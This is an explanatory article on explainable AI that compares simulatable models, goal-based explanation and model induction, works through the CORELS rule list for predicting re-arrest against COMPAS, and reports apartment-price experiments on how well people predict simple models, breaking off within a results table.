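# Three Ways to Explain a Machine Learning System: Simulatable Models, Goal-Based Explanation and Model Induction

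## The three kinds of explanation and where the division comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a certain output or took a certain action. Early AI programs mostly worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, but users often still didn't understand them, as Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). In machine learning, nobody writes the steps, because a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. The result is often a long list of numbers that works well but that no one can read. People who want to know why such a system did something can ask for a model small enough to check by hand, the goal that the action served, or a simplified version of the model. Different groups of researchers developed these three kinds of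 explanation for different kinds of system.

### One refusal and three answers

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels around a university campus. A porter sends it to the library by the footbridge, the shortest route. The robot rejects that route and goes by the road instead, and the porter asks why.

Suppose the robot rates routes by adding up points: three if the ground is wet, two if the slope is steeper than eight per cent, and one if the parcel weighs more than ten kilograms. It refuses any route that scores five or more. The bridge is wet and steep and the parcel is light, so the total is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 and the robot refuses to cross. The porter can redo that sum by hand, and can also see that on a dry day the total would have been two and the robot would have crossed. The three facts in the sum are *features*, the properties of a case that a model takes as its input.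 The points are *weights*, numbers that set how much each feature counts. A *simulatable model* is one whose whole calculation a person can carry out by hand in reasonable time. Another example is a small *decision tree*, a branching series of questions (is the ground wet? if so, is the slope steep?) in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

The robot could instead have a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The porter might then learn that the robot has two more parcels to deliver before it can recharge, and that it predicts the climb over the bridge would leave too little charge for the last one. This is a *goal-based explanation*, which accounts for an action by naming the goal it serves, the plan it belongs to or the belief that made it seem useful, rather than by citing weights. Such explanations suit an *agent*, which in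 the technical sense is any system that chooses a series of actions in an environment. An agent's *policy* is the function it uses to choose an action in each situation.

Finally, a *neural network* could choose the routes. A neural network sends its input, here camera pictures and map data, through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of what it receives and passes on a result. With several million weights, this is too much arithmetic for a porter to redo. Engineers call such a model a *black box* because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. They can still try to derive a simpler, readable model from it, which is *model induction*. One way is to run the network on 10,000 recorded routes and fit a small decision tree to its outputs. In this example, the tree rejects a route if the ground is wet and the slope is steep, and it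 agrees with the network on 9,400 of the 10,000 routes. A simple model fitted to a complex one's outputs is a *surrogate model*. Another way is to switch off parts of the network one by one, which researchers call *ablation*, and keep only the parts it needs to reject routes. The engineers might find that these parts respond to glare in the camera picture, whether or not there is any water.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

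The engineers now have two conflicting accounts of the same network. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates, and the tree's fidelity is 94 per cent. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The tree does badly by this standard because the network has no test for wetness. Wet ground shines, so "wet" and "glare" pick out nearly the same routes, and counting matching outputs will hardly separate the two accounts. A dry steel bridge on a bright morning would separate them, because the tree would predict a crossing and the network would reject the route. The engineers will discover this only if their recordings include such a morning.

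The tree and the ablation are *post hoc explanations*, made after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The sum of points is not post hoc, because the model is its own explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes the distinction in terms of use. An explanation that only rationalises behaviour can fit everything a system has done and still have little to do with the underlying decision, which matters a great deal to someone correcting a fault. The paper notes that some authors use the word "fidelity" for this distinction, so readers need to check what each paper means by it.

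Because the true cause of a model's output is unknown, researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by intervening on the network, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If an explanation picks out certain parts of the network as important, removing them should damage performance, and removing the others should change little. Kadem and Zheng distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how well an explanation matches human intuition. Part of the danger of an explanation like "It refused because the bridge was wet" is that it is highly plausible. They also discuss a known weakness of the removal test, which is that when two parts of a network do the same job, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

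Looking inside a network does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into readable features, only approximately reproduce that activity. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore groups them with surrogates as methods that rely on an approximation instead of the model's own computation.

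### Simulatable models

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) established the term "simulatability" in this literature. Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they meant different things. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else people can learn from it. He then divided transparency into three notions, which concern the whole model, its parts and the procedure that trained it.

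Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory are so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own. The porter's sum is decomposable because "three points for wet ground" makes sense on its own. If one feature were replaced with an anonymous score bought from a mapping company, the porter could still do the sum, so the model would stay simulatable, but the porter wouldn't know what that score meant. Conversely, a weighted sum over five thousand clearly named features is decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody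 will work through it by hand. Lipton also warns against reading too much into single weights. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum like the porter's), mathematicians can prove that training converges to one solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Knowing whether training will converge is useful when a system retrains itself unattended, but it doesn't help the porter, who wants to know about one bridge.

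Lipton's definition makes simulatability depend on the amount of calculation, so no family of models is simulatable automatically. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list (an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that applies decides) or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions applies only 20 of them to any one case, so anybody can trace a single prediction in a minute or two. But the tree can have 2^20 end points, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to survey. A person who can follow why the robot refused one bridge may therefore have no idea what it will do at the next. Lipton accordingly allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

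Lipton also doubted that transparency is always worth a loss in performance. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match people at complex tasks. A hospital that insists on models its doctors can follow may win their trust but give patients worse care.

### Goal-based explanation

Lipton wrote about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and mostly left agents aside. For other settings he referred readers to other work, including a study of how people interpret robots' movements. The literature on explaining agents developed largely separately.

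Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, named the two sides of this division. *Data-driven* explanation shows how the available data led a black-box model to its decision. *Goal-driven* explanation, which they also call explainable agency, means building agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. They treat it separately because people make sense of one another by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, and do the same with machines, a habit philosophers call taking the "intentional stance". A porter who gets no explanation will therefore guess at a motive, perhaps that the robot is avoiding the crowd on the bridge, and act on that guess next time. On this view, explaining a machine's goals replaces the user's guess, which can be dangerous if it is wrong and the machine is large or fast.

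The evidence behind these systems was thin when Anjomshoae and colleagues surveyed it. They began with 303 papers and kept 62 from the decade up to 2018, 30 of them from the last two years. Many were purely conceptual, had no evaluation, or dealt with fairly simple scenarios. The psychological argument also establishes only that people want explanations in terms of goals, not whether a given machine has goals.

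Whether a goal-based explanation is faithful depends partly on the agent's design. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, sort agents into deliberative ones, which keep a model of the world and plan ahead, reactive ones, which respond to each stimulus without such a model, and hybrids of the two. A deliberative agent stores its goals and beliefs as symbols, and an explanation can draw on a log of them. If the robot with the planner did reject the bridge to save charge, the sentence about charge is faithful as well as plausible. A reactive agent may have no plan to look up. An observer can still say that the neural-network robot avoids the bridge "in order to stay upright", and that sentence may predict its behaviour quite well, but the goal comes from the observer. Sado and colleagues place many current systems that learn by trial and error in the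 reactive group, so such cases are not rare.

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that tools for explaining classifiers are unsuited to explaining agents because they address a different question. A method that scores features can show which parts of the camera picture influenced the choice of the road, but not how taking the road contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what happens next. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw on the philosophy of explanation to distinguish *mechanistic* understanding ("How does something work?") from *functional* understanding ("What is its purpose?"). Someone can have either without the other. For example, most people know what their car's gearbox is for but not how it works. Simulatable models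 and model induction aim to explain the mechanism, and goal-based explanation aims to explain the purpose.

### DARPA's strategies and the wider sense of model induction

The term "model induction" came into common use in explainable AI (XAI) through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a four-year programme on the subject in May 2017. Gunning and Aha name three strategies that the agency had in mind when planning the programme.

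- *Deep explanation* changes the neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns more explainable features or produces explanations itself. One proposal was to take the methods that write captions for images and use them to train a second network that explains the first.
- *Interpretable models* are techniques that learn more structured or causal models from the start. The early examples include Bayesian rule lists and models of causal relationships.
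- *Model induction* experiments on any model as a black box and infers an approximate explainable model from how its outputs vary with its inputs.

Schwalbe and Finzel list several other names for model induction, including "model distillation" and the "student-teacher approach". Their definition is also based on observing inputs and outputs.

The division into simulatable models, goal-based explanation and model induction partly overlaps with DARPA's list. Simulatable models are a narrower class than DARPA's interpretable models, since a causal model can have a clear structure and still be too big to work through by hand. DARPA's list has no separate strategy for goal-based explanation. This is a little surprising, because autonomous systems were one of the programme's two problem areas and six of its eleven development teams worked on them. The likely reason is that DARPA was sorting techniques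 for making learned models more explainable, and a goal-based explanation can be added to almost any technique.

Deep explanation is no longer a separate category, and model induction now includes some of its methods. DARPA used "model induction" only for methods that imitate a network from outside. The wider sense also covers methods that open a network and cut it down or edit it until its rules are visible. The two are grouped together because both leave a person reading a small model in place of a large one and having to ask how far the small one can stand in for the large one. The wider grouping has some precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that recasts explainable AI as a branch of causal inference, lists the extraction of rules from neural networks in 1993 under "surrogate and simplified models", next to methods that never look inside. The drawback is that the grouping puts different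 kinds of evidence under one name. The campus robot's tree shares only its outputs with the network, while the parts that survive ablation are parts of the network itself.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this threefold division. It combines Lipton's vocabulary, the literature on agents and DARPA's term "model induction", used here in a broader sense than DARPA's.

### What the division leaves out, and how surveys divide the field now

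Many methods in everyday use fall outside this three-way division. The most widely used ones score each feature's contribution to one prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists the best known of these, SHAP and LIME, alongside explanation by example, which shows the user typical cases or the smallest change to the input that would have altered the verdict. The division also omits visualisation, including *saliency maps*, which highlight the regions of a picture to which the output is most sensitive. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. LIME falls only partly outside the division. Its output looks like a list of scores, but it gets them by fitting a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around one case, which makes it a surrogate method.

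Recent surveys mostly divide the field differently. According to *GFGE* (2026), the usual scheme first separates models with a transparent structure from post hoc methods, then sorts the post hoc methods by whether they explain one decision or the whole model, and by whether they work on one type of model or any. Kadem and Zheng use three classes: inherently interpretable models, post hoc explanation, and *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead classes mechanistic interpretability as a post hoc method that works only on particular types of model. The disagreement is partly about what "post hoc" means. Work on a finished network is post hoc by definition, but Kadem and Zheng use the term for methods that describe a model's behaviour without necessarily revealing its mechanism.

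In the most recent large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the field into behavioural methods, concept-based approaches, input attribution, probing (training a small classifier to test what information a network's internal activity contains) and mechanistic methods. Neither they nor Kadem and Zheng give goals a separate category. Baier and colleagues attribute this sort of gap to the field's history, in which DARPA's programme shaped priorities and many early advances concerned systems that make one decision at a time, such as image classifiers. They want a single taxonomy for explanations of sequential decisions, which does not yet exist. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already concluded that relying on just one existing approach may not be enough to map the field.

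Weight-sparse training, which pushes most of a network's weights to zero as the network learns, falls on the boundary between simulatable models and model induction. In their survey, Barez and colleagues class it as interpretability by design, alongside models built to be readable. If enough of the weights are zero, a person might follow part of the calculation by hand, as with a simulatable model. But someone still has to find the part that matters for a given behaviour and remove the rest, which is model induction.

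## A rule list for predicting re-arrest

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, was biased against black defendants. The company that makes COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so outsiders couldn't check the claim by reading it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could have done the same job. They wrote CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list for a set of data, and ran it on the Florida records that ProPublica had analysed.

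### The list and two defendants

The list predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years of being assessed. "Priors" are earlier offences.

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

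Angelino and colleagues count this as a three-rule list, because the last line is a default for everyone left over.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 19 and has no priors. The first rule applies to him, so the list predicts re-arrest regardless of the later rules. Maria, also invented, is 34 and has three priors. The first rule covers only men under 21, she is too old for the second, and the third requires more than three priors, so the default applies and the list predicts no re-arrest.

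Anyone who can do this can also see what would change the prediction. One more prior would reverse Maria's. Daniel's will reverse when he turns 21 if he still has no priors. A 19-year-old woman who, like Daniel, has no priors gets the opposite prediction from his.

### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS gives every candidate list a score, and lower is better:

score = (share of training records the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

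The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, each extra rule adds 0.01 to the score, so it has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to offset that penalty. The figures below are invented.

| List | Error | Rules | Score at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | 34.0% | 3 | 0.340 + 0.03 = 0.370 |
| With a fourth rule that removes 0.8 points of error | 33.2% | 4 | 0.332 + 0.04 = 0.372 |
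| With a fourth rule that removes 1.2 points of error | 32.8% | 4 | 0.328 + 0.04 = 0.368 |

CORELS would reject the first of these two possible fourth rules and keep the second. In a training set of 6,217 people, one percentage point is about 62 people. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005, or half a percentage point, for the Florida data, so a rule had to correct the predictions for about 31 people.

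The rules use 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is aged 18 to 20. Used singly or in pairs, these give about 122 possible conditions. CORELS only has to search over which conditions to use and in what order, because each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it catches. There are 122 × 121 × 120, or about 1.8 million, ways to choose and order three conditions. A laptop could check all 25 billion lists of up to five conditions in nine hours, but checking all lists of up to ten would take it 21 million years.

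The search avoids most of this work by using a lower bound. The first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't correct mistakes made by earlier ones. The mistakes already made, plus λ for each rule already used, therefore give a score that no list beginning with those rules can go below.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5 per cent, which at λ = 0.005 gives a score of 0.350. CORELS then tests a pair of opening rules that applies to 4,500 of the 6,217 people and misclassifies 2,150 of them. Those errors alone amount to 34.6 per cent of the records, and the two rules add 0.010 to the score, so every list that opens with this pair must score at least 0.356. CORELS discards all of these lists without evaluating them. This one calculation rules out about 1.7 million lists, counting only those with up to five rules. Computer scientists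 call this method *branch and bound*.

Several other bounds narrow the search, and one of them was essential for the Florida data. Some people in the records have identical features but different outcomes. Any model that uses only those features must give them all the same prediction, so it makes at least as many mistakes as there are people in the smaller group. CORELS adds these unavoidable mistakes to the lower bound. When Angelino and colleagues left this step out, the search ran for over two hours and filled about 250 gigabytes of memory without finishing. With every bound in place, it took about a minute on the same machine. It usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the time proving that no better list existed.

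That proof is the "certificate" in the algorithm's name. It shows that no other list built from these conditions has a better score on the training data at this λ. A different kind of model, or a list built from other facts about the defendants, might still be better.

### Accuracy against COMPAS and other models

The data cover people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Of 7,214 records, 6,907 were complete, and 46 per cent of the people in the complete records faced a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the records into ten parts, learned a rule list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

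On average, the rule lists predicted correctly for 66.5 per cent of people and COMPAS for 66.0 per cent. Results varied by almost two points from one part to another, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Both figures are also rather poor, since predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than people often take it to be. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in counting 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest, which discards the finer differences between scores. More importantly, COMPAS isn't a machine learning model. Experts designed it around a questionnaire, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that COMPAS, with its secret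 formula and more than 130 input factors, was no more accurate here than the rule list. It doesn't show whether a complicated learned model would have done better.

In a second test, Angelino and colleagues ran eight other learning algorithms on the same data, including random forests and AdaBoost, which combine many small models into one that nobody can follow. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is good evidence, but they ran most of the other algorithms at their default settings and gave all of them the same coarse features, with ages already grouped into bands. A random forest with the full records might have been more accurate.

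The rules varied more across training sets than the accuracy did. Seven of the ten training sets produced a three-rule list like the one above, except that the second rule covered ages 21 to 22. The other three also produced a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. When the researchers let the rules use only age and priors, all ten training sets produced the same two rules: predict re-arrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Accuracy was again comparable to COMPAS's.

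### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she uses cases like this one to argue that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, instead of black boxes with a separate explanation attached.

A surrogate model can't match a black box on every input, because if it did, people could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time explains one case in ten wrongly. Even a surrogate with high fidelity may not reflect how the black box works. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race counted in the linear model, and concluded that race counted in COMPAS. But age and criminal history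 are correlated with race in these data, so COMPAS may use only those and still produce scores that a model containing race can imitate.

Rudin also points to practical failures that a short list makes less likely. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. A judge is supposed to weigh that separately, but may not know that COMPAS omits it. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that the charge is missing. A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for a form with three entries.

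Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as ages and counts of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms' performance differed by at most one per cent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them, brought much larger gains, which a comparison on a fixed data set leaves out.

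Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, but argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra analyst time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. The harder obstacle is commercial, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests a legal ban on deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

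### Rashomon sets

A mandate like that would achieve little if good simple models were rare. Rudin expects them to exist in many fields, and her argument relies on the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the best model in some family has an error of 33 per cent and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family with an error of 34 per cent or less. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes, and used it for data that many different models fit about equally well.

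The argument is that limited data often can't single out one best model, so the Rashomon set is large. If the set is also varied, it probably includes some accurate simple models, though they may be hard to find.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) illustrate how likely it is that at least one simple model is near-best. Their example assumes a family of 100,000 complicated models, of which one per cent are near-best, with the simple models scattered through the family at random. The chance that m simple models all miss the near-best set is roughly 0.99 to the power m. For m = 526 that is about half a per cent, so at least one of the 526 would almost certainly be near-best.

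This is too generous as a guide to real data. Semenova and colleagues call the random scattering artificial, and real Rashomon sets are far smaller than one per cent of their families. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even large ones make up around 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all the models considered. At that rate, a random scatter would need more than 10³⁹ simple models for one to be likely to land in the Rashomon set.

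The argument needs a different assumption, which Semenova and colleagues also work out. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, and models that are close together have similar errors, then a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on errors over the whole population and not just the sample. But Semenova and colleagues suggest that when several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. The Florida data clearly fit this pattern.

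Noise may be part of the reason. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that anyone who suspects their data is noisy should expect simple models to perform well. Whether someone faces a new charge within two years depends on many things that court records don't contain, as the people with identical features but different outcomes show. So re-arrest is close to the ideal case for Rudin's argument, and a simple model's success there is weak evidence that simple models will do well on less noisy problems.

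Until recently the Rashomon set was mostly theoretical, because listing its members took too long. There are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with four levels and only 20 yes-or-no features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists near-optimal small trees from best to worst score. PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, gains speed by giving up the guarantee of finding every tree in the set. For each possible split, it quickly builds one good tree on each side and drops the split if the two together score too badly. Unlike CORELS, it can discard good trees this way, because a better tree may exist on either side than the one it built.

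Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with exact methods on 22 data sets. On each one, PRAXIS recovered on average at least 98 per cent of the Rashomon set. On a version of the COMPAS data it found the whole set in 0.09 seconds, while the exact methods took 7 and 65 seconds. A user can then look through the trees and choose one for another quality, such as fairness or the use of features that a court trusts.

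*REALITrees* (2026), which also works with Rashomon sets of small trees, describes the models in such a set as "indistinguishable based on training error alone". Two such models can still make different predictions for Daniel. Rudin counts this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but it also means that Daniel's result may depend on which one they pick.

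### How often accuracy suffers

Rudin co-authored the papers on CORELS, PRAXIS and Rashomon curves, so comparisons by other groups are worth considering too. Their results are mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. That supports starting with a simple model, but losing the last few per cent is still a trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models lost a limited amount of accuracy, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

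Larger gaps occur even in ordinary tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven data sets. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of a long series of decision trees, beat both a single decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on all seven. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 1.5 to 19 points on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The single trees were apparently not of the optimised kind that CORELS and its successors produce, so these results may overstate how much worse simple models perform, though optimisation would be unlikely to close a gap of 19 points.

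The largest recent benchmark of readable models includes no black boxes, so it doesn't settle the matter. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. On the 79 tasks that, like predicting re-arrest, involved sorting cases into two classes, they found no stable ranking among most of the methods, and a data set's characteristics did little to predict which method would do best. Methods that search for the smallest model took significantly longer to train, which confirms Rudin's point about effort.

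These results support Rudin's claim as worded. A trade-off between accuracy and simplicity isn't inevitable, and for noisy records about people it is often too small to matter. The results don't support the stronger claim that choosing a simple model never reduces accuracy. Someone has to measure the difference for each problem, which makes Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report it, easier to defend.

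### Data without meaningful features

Every line of the CORELS list depends on facts that somebody has already recorded, such as age and priors. A photograph records only the brightness of each pixel. A decision tree with three levels of questions about single pixels reached only about 50 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Part of the reason is that three levels give only eight end points, which is too few for ten digits. A tree of the same depth that used more readable features (the digit's width and height, its average brightness and two measures of its outline) did worse, at 33 per cent, and ten levels brought it only to around 50.

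In Lipton's terms, the pixel tree is simulatable but not decomposable. Anyone can check whether a given pixel is dark, but few could explain why a dark pixel there suggests the digit is a 7.

Rudin agrees that a small number of pixels is not a measure of readability, and replies that each field needs its own definition. For pictures, Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. To classify a bird, it might find that the head resembles one known sparrow's head and the throat resembles another's, and then add up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones that Rudin's colleagues built them from. The final sum is easy to follow, but the similarities come from a neural network with far too many weights to work through by hand. Rudin therefore defends a broader kind of readability and does not answer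 the objection to simulatable models.

### The limit of what people can compute

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay on AI safety, raises a more general objection. If a person can step through a model and reach the same answer in reasonable time, that person can do the task as well as the model, so a simulatable model must be at or below human level. The essay's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by exploring a great many possible continuations. If people could simulate this search in reasonable time, they could beat the program by copying it.

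The objection is correct about applying a model, but not about finding one. A person can apply the CORELS list in seconds, but no person could have compared the 28 million partial lists that CORELS examined to establish that this one was the best. People who use the published list may well predict better than they did by unaided judgement. Rudin replies similarly to the claim that black boxes reveal hidden patterns, arguing that if a pattern is strong enough to improve predictions, a readable model might capture it too. Rudin also describes a colleague who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables, before an algorithm helped to produce one.

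So the ceiling matters most when doing a task well takes a lot of calculation for each case. In chess, for example, no short list of rules will replace the search. Predicting re-arrest is different because most of the difficulty is in learning which few facts matter, and the prediction takes little computation after that.

The essay proposes relaxing Lipton's definition to what it calls "theory simulatability", which requires that a person who has studied an algorithm for a few hours can run it from memory, with unlimited paper and time. Tree search passes this test because its procedure is short, even though its calculations are long. A neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. But the relaxed definition drops Lipton's "reasonable time" requirement, and being able to check a decision in principle is of little use to a defendant who would need a century to do it. Even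 for short rule lists, ease of use is an assumption until somebody tests it on people.

### Readable and unfair

The CORELS list doesn't use race. Angelino and colleagues included race as a feature in one set of runs, but none of the best lists used it. Still, among people who faced no new charge, both the rule lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Both also missed a larger share of white than black defendants who did face a new charge. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these records were younger and had more priors on average (4.4 against 2.6), so any model that relies on age and priors will tend to produce this pattern.

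Whether that makes the list unfair depends on what one thinks of the inputs. The list predicts new charges rather than new crimes. If the police charge one group more readily than another for the same conduct, both the priors and the outcome will reflect that difference, and so will predictions from even a simple rule like "more than three priors". *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes the general danger for another family of readable models. A model that uses few features may show no effect of race because the bias enters through another feature, such as postcode, where readers don't think to look for it.

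The same paper warns that a model with few features can ignore a small group and still look accurate overall. This can happen in CORELS because it penalizes each added rule. At λ = 0.005, a rule must correct the predictions for about 31 people in the training set to be included, so CORELS would leave out a rule that corrected them for only 20 people with unusual circumstances.

Rudin replies that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in a model they can read. Daniel's lawyer, for example, can see that the list predicts his re-arrest because he is a man under 21, despite his clean record. The lawyer can object that the prediction would have been different for a woman, and can point out that a version of the list without sex did about as well. With COMPAS, the lawyer would have had only a number to argue about. Reading the list exposes the problem, but a court still has to decide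 what it considers fair and what to do with Daniel. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are purely predictive and unsuitable for setting policy, because they include neither causes nor the harm done by each of the two kinds of mistake.

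## Experiments on whether people can predict a simple model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through it in reasonable time. This leaves open how many people will get the right answer, which researchers measure with *forward simulation*. They give someone an input and some information about the model, such as its weights or an explanation, ask what the model will output, and check the answer against the real output. In the *counterfactual* version, the person first learns the output for one input and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Many papers also call success on these tests "simulatability", so the word can refer to a property of the model or to how well people predict it. The tests work even on models that nobody could run by hand, because people only have to predict the output.

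### One apartment price, two models

Suppose a model prices apartments at $300,000 for each bathroom plus $900 for each square foot, minus $200,000. An apartment with two bathrooms and 1,100 square feet comes to $600,000 + $990,000 − $200,000 = $1,390,000. The calculation takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, which many people could do in their heads after a little practice.

A second invented model keeps those three numbers and adds six more features.

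| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Square feet | 1,100 | 900 | 990,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Total rooms | 5 | −15,000 | −75,000 |
| Days on the market | 45 | −200 | −9,000 |
| Monthly maintenance fee | 1,250 | −30 | −37,500 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.15 | −120,000 | −18,000 |
| Miles to a school | 0.3 | −50,000 | −15,000 |
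| Fixed adjustment | | | −200,000 |
| **Price** | | | **$1,355,500** |

This takes 16 operations instead of four. The six extra features partly cancel out and change the price by only $34,500, so both models give $1.4 million when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The 12 extra operations therefore don't change the rounded answer, but nobody can know that before doing them. The negative weight on total rooms also looks like a mistake, but it partly offsets the weight on bedrooms, which are counted again in total rooms.

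### The apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested models of these two sizes on 3,800 people in four experiments. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't fit them to the results. The group averages below come from the version published in 2021.

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The eight-feature model kept those numbers and added weights for the other six features. For the main comparison, the researchers picked apartments for which both models predicted the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. The four groups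 with a model differed only in whether it used two features or eight and whether they could see its weights. A fifth group had no model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group, from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the real price for each. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The first three columns of figures are averages over the ten ordinary apartments among these twelve. The last column is for an odd apartment, described below.

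| Group | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model | Error in estimating the real price | Own estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
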